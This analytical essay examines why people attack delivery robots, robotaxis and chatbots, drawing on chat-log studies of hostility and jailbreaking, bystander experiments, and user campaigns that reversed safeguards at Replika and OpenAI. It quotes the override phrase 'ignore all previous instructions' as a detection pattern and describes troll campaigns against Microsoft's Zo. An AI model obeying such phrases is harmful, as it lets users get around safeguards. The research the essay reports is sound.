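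Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communication at the University of Pennsylvania, gave her reasons for blocking Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia, which had arrived in the city in March. She had spent months standing in front of them, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). On 14 October 2026, she stepped into the path of one as she was leaving a flu shot appointment. Police asked her to let it pass and arrested her when she repeatedly refused.

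Marvin told PhillyVoice that she was protesting against "corporations that displace human delivery workers". She made the same argument to local broadcasters, whom Wilkins (2026) quotes at some length in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*. None of the quoted remarks concerned the robot's looks or manner, and its looks presumably did not affect her decision to block it.

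Jobs are only one of several complaints. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago on 31 August 2026 after what the company called a deployment error. Coco apologised and said that being "a good neighbor" mattered to it. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (NBC News, 2026) covers a lawsuit against Starship by a parking attendant, who alleges that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in 2023. These grievances come from what the robots did or allegedly did, and would exist whatever the companies had said about the robots' purpose.

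The purpose seems to have mattered more in San Francisco, where an animal shelter used a patrol robot to monitor homeless people. Residents knocked it over and smeared it with faeces, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. A similar robot watching an empty warehouse might have attracted less anger. But the drunk man who knocked over a security robot in Mountain View in 2017 had no known objection to its job. Popular Science also mentions an intruder who ran over a security robot with a vehicle while fleeing a healthcare centre, perhaps only because it was in the way.

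### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis have attracted similar treatment for longer. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise the cars with traffic cones. They objected to the spread of the cars, but stopping an expensive machine with a cheap piece of plastic was also something of a challenge. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that California had just allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to offer rides around the clock. The protesters' argument grew stronger soon afterwards, when one driverless car drove into wet cement and nearly a dozen others blocked streets after a concert.

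Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that Denver police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars at least 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. He has also blocked the cars with traffic cones and a Toyota. The Toyota belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for a rival ride service, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). That suggests he is a driver who fears for his income, but nobody has confirmed this, and he may just be doing it for fun.

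Neither the Denver count nor the list of attacks on delivery robots gives a rate. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, but that figure includes all the company's cities. Dividing 30 eggings by those miles would also reveal little about the public, because one person threw all the eggs. For delivery robots, the number of known attacks depends heavily on how many people film them. An operator could produce a more useful figure from its own records by counting attacks per thousand deliveries in each city and estimating how many different people were responsible.

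Whether a likeable system is safer depends partly on how many different people attack it. If a few determined people carry out most of the attacks in a city, a more appealing design could make everyone else behave better and still leave the total almost unchanged. Marvin, for example, has blocked so many robots that she has lost count.

### Protest and sabotage

Marvin standing on a pavement and a man trying to throw a robot off a bridge both count as sabotage, and a company that wants its meals delivered has to plan for both. But the two acts are not morally or legally alike, and a provider that treated every obstruction as vandalism would misunderstand much of the opposition it faces.

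Some opponents sue or complain to officials without interfering with the machines. The parking attendant in Arizona went to court. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor of San Francisco complained to the state that Waymo's cars had made holiday traffic worse. Lawsuits and official complaints may cost a company far more than a kicked robot, but they don't belong in a list of security incidents because they attack neither the system nor its safeguards.

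Marvin's case is harder because she damaged nothing. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes her earlier blockades as delays of a few minutes each. But she did stop the robot from working, which a protester with a placard would not have done. Police charged her with one count of disorderly conduct. Marvin says the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, entitles her to demonstrate on a pavement, and she plans to contest the charge. The arrest doesn't settle whether her protest was lawful. Wilkins raises the wider question of who must make room when a private company's machines need to use a public pavement.

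Prosecutors don't always treat an attack that costs the company money as a crime, either. Denver's prosecutors said they didn't believe the egg thrower had committed a crime, because the eggs had caused no damage, though officials were still investigating in early December 2026. Waymo disagrees, saying it has had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

Violence is different, partly because someone may be inside the car, and an attacker who thinks only of the owner, or of robots in general, can easily forget the passenger. Barmann describes an attack on a Waymo in San Francisco that left its passenger helpless and in serious danger. In Los Angeles in July 2026, police arrested a man after he allegedly attacked a Waymo on Sunset Boulevard, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

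### Whether a friendly face helps

Makers of delivery robots seem to hope people will be nice to a sweet-looking machine. Some of the robots have glowing eyes, and WTOP News (2026), in a report on food delivery in Washington, compares Coco's robots to the lovable one in Pixar's *WALL-E*.

There is some evidence that sounds of distress from a robot can deter people from hurting it. Popular Science describes an experiment by Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands, who let people choose between doing a boring task and giving a robot a hard shake. They readily shook a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. Unlike participants in many earlier experiments, they had an alternative to hurting the robot. But they had no grievance against it. They only wanted to avoid boredom, and most people can be talked out of hurting something for such a weak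 reason.

A grievance gives people a stronger reason to attack a machine than a challenge does, and sympathy for the machine may not stop them. In Keijsers and Bartneck's energy-supply experiment, some people who had just watched warnings about robots taking jobs punished a robot more if they saw more mind in it. A face that makes a delivery robot look clever could similarly provoke a courier who is worried about losing work. This is speculative, because the experiment didn't involve couriers or delivery robots.

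A cute design may influence bystanders more than attackers. According to The Business Times, Jag Gonzalez, a 28-year-old in Los Angeles, found a delivery robot lying face down and set it upright, as he had done for other robots. Three hours later he saw a man kicking the same robot and tried to stop him. The man crouched, looked into its glowing eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. The robot's face may have helped win Gonzalez's sympathy, though he might have rescued a plain box on wheels too. It didn't deter the man who was kicking it.

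When people object to the job a robot does, the company has to answer that objection. WTOP News reports that Coco's robots in Washington take deliveries that other drivers don't want. If this is true, it is a better answer to Marvin's objection than giving the robots glowing eyes. Data on couriers' orders and earnings before and after the robots arrived would show whether the robots take only unwanted deliveries.

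People can resent an AI product because it is presented as a friend. Friend, an American start-up, sells a pendant that listens to its wearer's conversations and sends messages about them. In autumn 2025 it covered much of the New York subway with advertisements that defined a friend as someone who listens, responds and supports you. People wrote on them, complaining about surveillance and telling readers to find real friends. They were attacking the stated purpose, so a warmer slogan would have made things worse. The founder, Avi Schiffmann, said he had left plenty of white space because he expected New Yorkers to comment. If so, the advertisements were also a challenge, and the people who defaced them gave the company publicity.

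### The robot that relied on strangers

The destruction of hitchBOT doesn't fit neatly into either category. In 2015, the cheerful three-foot robot with pool noodles for arms began hitchhiking across the United States, having crossed Canada the same way the year before. Popular Science reports that after two weeks and about 300 miles, people found it abandoned in Philadelphia with its head missing and its arms torn off.

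Destroying hitchBOT was not much of a challenge, since it guarded nothing and took no skill to break. Still, its journey was in effect a test of whether people would be kind to it, and such a test may tempt someone who likes to spoil things. The robot also took nobody's job and earned no company a profit, so it gave people little reason for grievance beyond a general dislike of robots. Popular Science quotes the neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska, who suggests that people may ostracise robots as members of an outside group. That could apply here, but whoever destroyed hitchBOT never explained why, and may simply have been drunk or bored.

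Popular Science suggests that hitchBOT might have fared better if it had begged for mercy. That may be right, but the robot was also at risk because it met so many strangers. If each one had a 1% chance of attacking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack after a hundred strangers would be about 63%. If begging had halved each stranger's chance of attacking, it would still be about 39%.

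## Whether hostile users are attracted or provoked

Chatbots, like hitchBOT, are exposed to many strangers. Some attract more hostile users than others, so the amount of abuse a chatbot receives may depend more on who uses it than on how it replies.

Hostility that users bring with them (selection) is easy to mistake for hostility that a system's behavior provokes (elicitation). Suppose a company put identical chatbots on a gardening website and on a forum where people swap jailbreak prompts. The forum's chatbot would probably receive far more abuse, even though both reply in the same way. An engineer who saw only the abuse totals might conclude that the forum's chatbot was provoking people and rewrite its replies unnecessarily.

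Better replies can reduce only the hostility that a chatbot provokes. If the chatbot attracts users who are already hostile, the company needs a different remedy, such as changing where it advertises or who can open an account, and that may only send the same people to another company's chatbot. The two causes can also combine, as when someone arrives in a bad mood and then gets a wrong answer.

### Counting hostility in chat logs

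Zeng and colleagues used 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models to try to separate selection (attracting hostile users) from elicitation (provoking users to hostility). The conversations come from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a dataset collected between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could try and compare models. Even the best models then made many more mistakes than current ones do.

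Zeng and colleagues used two detectors. One matched word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and well-known jailbreak phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". The other used labels from OpenAI's moderation tool, which had checked every message for harassment, hate, sexual content and violence.

Zeng and colleagues measured agreement between the word patterns and the moderation tool's harassment and hate labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two classifiers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.12. The detectors agreed on about 97% of messages, but only because both flagged almost none. The moderation tool misses jailbreak prompts that contain no offensive words, while the word patterns usually miss offensive messages that aren't aimed at the assistant, such as a request for a racist joke.

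Many of the flagged messages were false alarms. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of them and used the results to estimate the number of messages in which users mistreated the assistant.

| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged to be mistreatment | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
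| Harassment and hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |

The real cases make up 0.90% of the 1.5 million user messages, and most were not insults. Going by the rates for each category, about 0.35% of messages were jailbreak attempts, about 0.32% were sexual demands, and about 0.13% swore at, insulted or threatened the assistant. The patterns for sexual demands also match plain requests for erotic stories, which some people wouldn't call mistreatment.

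The 0.90% estimate covers only messages that at least one of the two detectors flagged. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found that four were mistreatment by the same rules. If that rate held throughout the dataset, the detectors would have missed many times more mistreatment than they found, but 29 messages from one part of the data are too few to show that it does. All four also involved role-play or requests for forbidden content. The estimate is therefore a rough figure for recognisable mistreatment on one testing site.

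### Before and after the first reply

Some models received far more hostility than others. The moderation tool flagged a user for harassment in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and in 7.21% of conversations with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. These were the lowest and highest rates among the 24 models with at least 2,000 conversations.

To find out why, Zeng and colleagues looked separately at the first message of each conversation, which the user wrote before the model had replied. The harassment rate in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, a 36-fold difference. In later messages, it ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 1.14 for first messages and 0.44 for later ones.

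The difference between models was largest at the start. If the models' replies had caused most of it, it should have started small and grown once people had read some replies. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the variation comes from the users each model attracts. Part of the 36-fold gap came from people repeatedly pasting the same opening prompt, but the gap was still about 15-fold after the researchers removed duplicates.

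However, this measure captures hostility towards the assistant poorly. It relies on the harassment and hate labels, and the table's figures imply that only about 13% of messages with those labels were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest asked for offensive material or described abuse of somebody else. The result is therefore better evidence that certain models attract people who want offensive content than that they attract people who want to insult a chatbot.

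The first message is also an imperfect test of whether users arrive hostile. The dataset doesn't identify users, so someone who had just left one conversation angry and opened another would count as hostile from the start. A person who arrives intending to abuse the model may also begin politely. The odds that a user's message matched the hostile word patterns were about 27 times as high if their previous message had matched them, so some of the hostility after a reply must be a continuation of earlier hostility.

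Jailbreaking and insults followed different patterns over a conversation. Attempts to pressure the model, mainly jailbreak phrases and aggressive demands, appeared in 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second ones, then rose to 0.74% by the twelfth. Many people evidently arrived with a prompt ready to paste. The 6,403 messages with jailbreak phrases included only 2,199 different texts, and one template appeared 191 times.

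The rate of swearing, insults and threats rose from 0.84% at the start of conversations to 1.25% by the twelfth message. When Zeng and colleagues followed only conversations of at least twelve messages, the rate still rose, from 0.53% in the second message to 1.25% in the twelfth, so the increase didn't happen just because hostile people talk for longer. Zeng and colleagues interpret the early jailbreaks as premeditated and the later insults as growing frustration.

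The evidence for growing frustration is weaker than the evidence for prepared jailbreaks. Nearly nine in ten messages in the insult group were there because of swear words, but the judge classified only 11.5% of the sampled swearing as abuse of the assistant. Much of the rest came from fiction and role-play, which may become cruder as a story goes on.

Politeness can also decline without any particular provocation. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which users became less polite to an AI over a session, but more slowly when it had a human-like avatar. This suggests that a persona can affect behaviour after the conversation has begun, although a drop in politeness is much milder than making threats.

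### What attracted people to each model

A model can attract hostile users only if they know which model they are using, and on the testing site they often didn't. Visitors could pick one model, pick two to compare, or have the site choose two at random and hide their names. When the names were hidden, a model's reputation couldn't affect who talked to it, and chance alone decided which of the available models received a hostile opening message.

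The released data don't mark which conversations had hidden model names. With that information, researchers could run a much better test. If reputation attracts hostile users, first messages should differ between models when users choose the model and hardly differ when the site assigns it at random. With random assignment, any large differences that appeared after the first reply would be good evidence that the models provoke hostility. Researchers would need to compare models available in the same weeks, because the site added models over time and its visitors may have changed.

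Even if names did attract hostile users, it isn't clear what people inferred from them. Someone might choose a model because its maker advertises it as unrestricted, which would be an effect of its stated purpose. They might also choose it because friends say it rarely refuses, which would be an effect of its reputation, and that may come entirely from how the model behaves. The site presented nearly all the models as things to try out, so the data are of little use for comparing an AI presented as a companion with one presented as a tax adviser.

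Differences within one family of models suggest that a maker's name and description are not the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues report that the moderation tool flagged something the user wrote in 22.8% of conversations with Vicuna-33B but only 3.2% of those with Vicuna-13B, a smaller model from the same team. One possible reason is that a Vicuna model was the site's default, so visitors with no preference used it, while using another model took a deliberate choice. A few people may also have sent huge numbers of messages, since the site required no registration and some conversations seem to have come from automated scripts. Most of the flagged conversations with Vicuna-33B were sexual, so word may also have spread that it was good at erotica.

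Well-protected models did not always put people off, either. The tool flagged user messages in 5.0% of conversations with GPT-4, compared with 2.3% of those with GPT-3.5, its less capable predecessor. Some people may have seen GPT-4 as the greater challenge.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the site's visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. Trying to break a model was fairly normal there but would be odd on a bank's website. The audit gives a provider good reason to check who its users are before blaming its chatbot, but the provider can't infer much from it about how hostile those users are likely to be.

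### Why apologies come before insults

Within a conversation, users were hostile more often right after the assistant apologized. Their next message matched the hostile word patterns 3.16% of the time after an apology, compared with 1.66% after other replies. The harassment labels gave a similar result, and the association was positive in 20 of the 23 models that Zeng and colleagues could test separately.

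Yet models that apologised more often tended to receive less hostility overall after their replies (correlation −0.47 across 24 models). Both results can be true, as a hypothetical example shows.

| | Share of replies that are apologies | Hostile messages after an apology | Hostile messages after other replies | Hostile messages overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
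| Model B | 5% | 4% | 2% | 2.1% |

Users of both models are hostile twice as often after an apology as after other replies. But Model A apologises four times as often as the other model and still receives much less hostility, because its users are less hostile whatever it has just written.

Assistants mostly apologise when something has gone wrong, so the problem may be what annoys the user, not the apology. Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies make matters worse. In their sample, 57% of genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer. Even so, the association remained when they left out replies that their detector classed as refusals, and it weakened but didn't disappear when they allowed for whether the user had already been hostile.

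The researchers didn't measure whether the reply before the apology was correct, so they couldn't separate the effect of the apology from the effect of the mistake. A fair test would have an assistant make the same mistake with every user and apologise to half of them, chosen at random.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models differed because the apologetic ones had received more training in polite and helpful behaviour, and so attracted calmer users and frustrated them less. Their data support only the claim about frustration. If apologetic models had attracted calmer users, those users' first messages should have been less hostile, but apology rates had almost no relationship with hostility in first messages (a correlation of 0.05). It seems more likely that these models gave better answers. A company that made its chatbot apologise more often without improving its answers shouldn't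 expect the same benefit.

### Most frustrated users stay civil

If frustration alone were enough to make people abusive, abuse would be very common. Shao and colleagues found some kind of friction in 49.7% of the Claude conversations they studied, meaning anything that slowed the user down, from a vague request to an invented fact. Users were rude in only 0.9% of conversations. Even if every rude conversation had involved friction, more than 98% of the conversations with friction would have passed without rudeness. (The resemblance to Zeng and colleagues' 0.90% is a coincidence, since their figure counts individual messages and includes jailbreaks.)

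People who program with AI agents object even more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on public projects. The programmers corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. The study didn't count insults, but a system that treated every objection as hostility would usually be wrong.

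These figures suggest that provocation matters mainly for a minority of people who are already inclined to lash out. If so, a more reliable chatbot would receive less abuse, mainly because it would give them fewer excuses.

### The people who talked to Zo

Researchers have to read whole conversations to learn why someone is talking to a chatbot, because word patterns don't reveal it. Brinkman and Grudin (2024) did so for *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, a study of Zo, the chatbot that Microsoft released in North America in late 2016, some months after Tay failed. Zo had the persona of a quirky 21-year-old woman and chatted with more than a million people before Microsoft closed it in 2019.

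Analysts read the complete logs of 2,000 users and assigned each user a main motive. The table shows these motives, excluding the 26% who had barely tried Zo.

| Main motive | Share of interested users | What the users did |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 31.2% | Chatted about daily life or celebrities, argued for fun, practised English |
| Testing | 16.7% | Explored what Zo could do |
| Trolling | 16.1% | Tried to get Zo to say something offensive |
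| Skills | 11.9% | Played its games or had it roll dice |
| Adult | 10.1% | Sought sexual or romantic role-play |
| Companionship | 9.2% | Sought friendship, comfort or advice |
| Abuse | 4% | Insulted Zo or tried to dominate it |

The paper gives two figures for abuse, 4% in the text and 10.1% in a table. The 4% figure is probably right, because the shares then add up to 99.2% rather than 105.3%. The figure for adult conversation is also 10.1%, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row.

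These shares describe a deliberately balanced sample, not Zo's users as a whole. Brinkman and Grudin took 500 people from each of four messaging services and similar numbers of light and heavy users, so a service with few users but many trolls would count as much as a large, friendly one. The categories were also hard to apply. The first three analysts to read a user's log agreed on the motive only 20% of the time, and the team had to add more analysts until a majority emerged.

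Even so, the study shows how different hostile users can be. Trolls wanted Zo to say something they could post online to embarrass Microsoft, and had little interest in Zo itself. Over 900 of them, organised through the message boards 4chan and 8chan, sent Zo almost 200,000 messages in a six-day attack. Microsoft's staff first noticed it when the word "Tay" suddenly became common in users' messages. They had joined the forums to learn the trolls' methods, and eventually blocked the attack.

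Zo does not seem to have provoked the trolls. Its description was warmer than that of Tay, an earlier chatbot from the same company, and the trolls apparently came because Tay's failure had been so entertaining. A provider's new product can therefore attract hostile users because of one it has already withdrawn.

The trolls also harmed other users. When they discovered that Zo offered a helpline to people who mentioned suicide, some pretended to be suicidal to send emergency services out on false calls. Microsoft had to withdraw the feature, so people in real distress lost it.

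Abusive users were a more mixed group. Some, whom Brinkman and Grudin call ragers, cursed at Zo and often had no real conversation with it. Others began innocently but turned on it at the slightest provocation and ignored its apologies. A third group behaved like ordinary users at first, then tried to break Zo down and make it call them "master". A few of them came back every day.

The method of Zeng and colleagues would wrongly count the later messages of patient manipulators, and of trolls who chatted pleasantly while looking for a weakness, as a response to the chatbot. The term "elicitation" also overstates Zo's role in the hostility of people who turned on it over almost nothing. They needed some provocation, but any chatbot would eventually have supplied it.

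### How replies affect different kinds of user

Microsoft's chatbot Zo stopped replying for a while after repeated offensive messages. According to Brinkman and Grudin, these timeouts usually made raging users angrier, and they went on cursing whether or not Zo answered. So the timeouts seem to have provoked some hostility, but users who keep cursing at a silent chatbot don't need much provocation. Microsoft didn't assign timeouts at random, so researchers can't tell from the logs how long these users would have raged without one.

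Other users reacted differently to Zo's defences. When it deflected sexual messages, some people made the rejection part of their role-play, casting Zo as a cold woman who would eventually warm to them. Trolls looked for ways round the blocks. Some users who had come for friendship were badly hurt when Zo contradicted itself or seemed unkind. A single policy can therefore calm one user and provoke another, so an average across all users may hide both effects.

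Current assistants vary widely in how they handle abuse. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran 48 trials with each of eight models, sending a harmless request followed by four increasingly hostile messages about the same task. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the conversation in half of its trials. Claude Fable 5 never did, but in 42 trials it stepped back and offered to help later. Grok 4.5 continued with some part of the task in 44.

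Guey and colleagues wrote the abuse themselves, so they measured how the models behaved, not how people would react. A company could measure people's reactions by randomly assigning its abusive users to an assistant that leaves, one that sets a condition, or one that keeps working, and counting how many were still abusive a week later. Zo's timeouts are a reason to report the results separately for different kinds of user.

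### Whether people who abuse robots also abuse people

If hostility mostly comes from users, those who abuse machines may be unpleasant to everyone. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) tested this in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*. They randomly picked 20 people who had sent abusive tweets to either of two human-like robots, Bina48 and Sophia, and 20 whose tweets to the robots were not abusive. Then they read 50 other tweets that each person had posted just before and after the one to the robot.

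On average, 15% of the other tweets by people who had abused a robot were abusive, compared with 3% for people who had not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that insulting a robot was in character for these people.

However, the sample was only 40 people, all on the same social network, where insults may get more attention than in a private chat. Members of the abusive group also varied widely in how abusive they were, so a few very nasty accounts could explain much of the average. The researchers defined abuse broadly, including sexist remarks and calling the robot stupid. They also counted abusive content in people's tweets generally, which differs slightly from counting attacks on other people.

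Users' disposition probably doesn't fully explain their hostility. Brinkman and Grudin cite a comparison by Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015), who found profanity in 80% of exchanges with the chatbot Cleverbot and in 15% of instant-message exchanges between humans. Many people who swear at a chatbot may therefore be more restrained with their friends. But people who choose to talk to Cleverbot may also swear more than average. Randomly assigning people from the same group to chat with a human or a chatbot would help show which explanation matters more.

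Strait and colleagues point out that the abusive users in their study may have had lasting antisocial personalities or may just have been in a bad mood. The data can't separate the two explanations because all the tweets came from around the same time as the message to the robot. Reading the same people's tweets from a year earlier would have helped. For a provider, banning an account makes more sense if its owner is always abusive, while a short pause might be enough for someone having a bad day.

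## Why protecting the character is not protecting the safeguards

Providers can ban or suspend hostile users, but they also benefit from users who protect a system without being asked. Some choose not to attack it, some step in when others attack it, and some defend it against the company that runs it. All three groups may be fond of the character, but that fondness doesn't always protect the safeguards and sometimes gives people a reason to remove them.

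A user who never insults a chatbot may still try to jailbreak it. A jailbreak prompt can be polite, and most of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed seem to have had nothing against the models they attacked.

### Bystanders to a bullied robot

People who watch videos of robot abuse often say it makes them angry. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people intervene when they are in the room. The researchers paired each of 48 adults with an actor who pretended to be another participant. The two took turns matching Braille symbols to letters while Cozmo, a small toy robot, watched. After the experimenter left, the actor got answers wrong and took his frustration out on the robot. He began by telling it to stop looking and calling it a "stupid toy", and ended by shaking it and knocking it over.

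The robot behaved in one of six ways, and eight participants saw each. For half the participants, it looked happy at right answers and sad at wrong ones. For the other half, it ignored the results. When the actor abused it, it did nothing, looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds, or acted sad at first and angry later.

Of the 48 participants, 45 helped the robot by setting it upright, 38 of them in front of the actor, after about seven seconds on average. Twenty-seven said something to discourage him, such as asking why he was angry, but nobody told him outright to stop.

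The robot's reaction to the abuse made no detectable difference to how many people intervened. Nearly everyone picked the robot up whatever it did, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The reaction did affect how people felt. They rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 out of 7 when the robot shut down, compared with 5.13 when it acted sad and angry and 5.06 when it did nothing. Acting angry may have made some people less sympathetic. All five complaints that the robot was annoying came from people who had seen it react emotionally.

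Participants' reports of their own conduct were also unreliable. Nineteen participants who had set the robot upright said they had not intervened. When the robot had responded to people's answers, 17 of 24 participants said they had intervened, compared with 10 of 24 when it had ignored them. Yet only 4 participants moved the responsive robot during the task, while 12 moved the unresponsive one. Tan and colleagues suspect that people felt freer to move a robot that had no obvious part in the task.

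Participants most often helped out of pity, but many had practical reasons. Some wanted the robot to work or thought the experiment needed it, and one said, "I don't have robot repair money." They were protecting the deployment and its owner more than the character, and might have done the same for a machine with no face.

Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020) tried using other robots to prompt people to step in, in *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, a participant and a researcher posing as a second participant built things from wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots. Whenever one robot made a mistake, the researcher mistreated it, eventually throwing it across the table. Each time, the mistreated robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. The other two robots ignored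 this for some participants, and for others they turned towards the victim and looked sad.

People were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. Yale Daily News reports that some told the abuser to stop or acted in advance to prevent more abuse. Nobody had intervened so directly in the 2018 experiment. However, the sad robots did not increase people's empathy for the victim or their sense that it was being abused, and Marynel Vázquez, who led the research, said the team didn't know what had motivated people to help. The researcher who was mistreating the robot also remarked that the others "looked sad for him", which may have made it easier for a shy participant to object. Five people who didn't intervene said they had felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about a confrontation.

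Sympathy for the robot also had limits. In a pilot version where the robot wrecked something the participant had helped build, one participant then joined in mildly mistreating it. *Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that people were less willing to intervene when someone bullied a robot than when someone bullied a human.

Bystanders respond to visible cruelty, so their intervention can protect a robot's character and hardware while leaving its safeguards exposed. A passer-by might object if a stranger shook a security robot, but would see only a friendly chat if the stranger charmed it into unlocking a door. Bystanders can do even less for a chatbot, because most conversations with one are private.

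### Replika's users and the company

In February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reported that the company had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. Users could pay $69.99 a year to make the chatbot a romantic partner. After the change, the chatbot answered sexual messages with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

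Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said she had felt the need to set safety and ethical standards. Italy's data protection authority had banned the app early that month, citing reports that children and "emotionally fragile people" could get sexual content from it. But Kuyda said the ban had nothing to do with her decision.

Many users reacted as if the company had injured someone they loved. "It feels like they basically lobotomized my Replika," one man told Tong. Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his chatbot, Lily Rose, called her "a shell of her former self". Users demanded the old version back, and PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes a huge spike in one-star reviews.

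The company partly gave in before the end of March. Tong reported in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that only users who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give people "their partners back exactly the way they were". In the same announcement, quoted by Motherboard, she called Replika "a companion in the truest sense of a word".

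This arrangement helped the users who had lost the most. It made less sense as a safeguard, because a user's sign-up date is a poor guide to whether they are a child or emotionally fragile. The restriction might have protected some of the users who most wanted it lifted.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

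*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", 16 (about 52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The group is small, but the difference suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew the model caused some of the anger.

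The campaign went on long after the first reversal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages that 6,270 accounts published between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts had about 58 million views. The campaigners were persistent, averaging about ten posts each, but they were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

Wu used a language model to classify what the posts asked for and why. The table covers the 27,560 posts that made at least one specific demand. A post could make several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

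| Demand | Posts | Share of posts with a demand | Share of these posts citing trust or a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 12,748 | 46% | 9% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42% | 25% |
| Undo changes to how the model behaves | 5,746 | 21% | 12% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 5,463 | 20% | 11% |
| Stop stigmatising users and their relationships with AI | 3,563 | 13% | 38% |
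| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 3,371 | 12% | 41% |
| Make the transition fairer | 3,203 | 12% | 7% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use | 976 | 4% | 15% |
| Compensate users | 311 | 1% | 3% |

Many campaigners wanted more than the return of a friend. The most common demand was for OpenAI to account for its decisions, and fewer than one in ten of the posts making that demand mentioned trust or a relationship as a reason. In Wu's data, 28% of the posts that gave any reason said that the available alternatives were not good enough. This only partly fits the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which suggests that theories of attachment support reading the campaign as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

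### Affection as a reason to undo a safeguard

Some of the changes that users opposed were meant to make ChatGPT safer. According to Wu, OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In September 2025, OpenAI also said it might send some sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen. A provider can reasonably want a more careful model to answer someone in distress. To a user attached to GPT-4o, this could mean losing a trusted companion when they most needed it.

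It is hard to tell how often users opposed such measures out of affection. In 5,746 posts, users wanted OpenAI to undo changes to the model's behaviour. They cited trust or a relationship in about 700 of these posts, but more often complained that the alternatives were inadequate (39%) or praised GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers (30%).

These figures could understate affection, because Wu counted praise for the model's empathy under style. They could also overstate opposition to safeguards, because the category combines safety measures with other changes to the model. Wu has not yet tested how reliably the language model classified the demands. The data show that some people opposed such changes out of attachment, but not that most opponents did.

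*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If a provider discovers that a popular model is dangerous, users who love it will make it harder to withdraw, whether or not the model has any drive to survive. At least one member of OpenAI's technical staff thought GPT-4o was unsafe. In a post that Wu quotes, he called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

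OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, about six months after first removing it. The company had said that some users needed more time and preferred the model's conversational style, so the delay may have been a reasonable concession to customers. A company that had found an urgent danger might have resisted the same pressure. Even so, users' attachment helped reverse a decision within weeks in both this case and Replika's.

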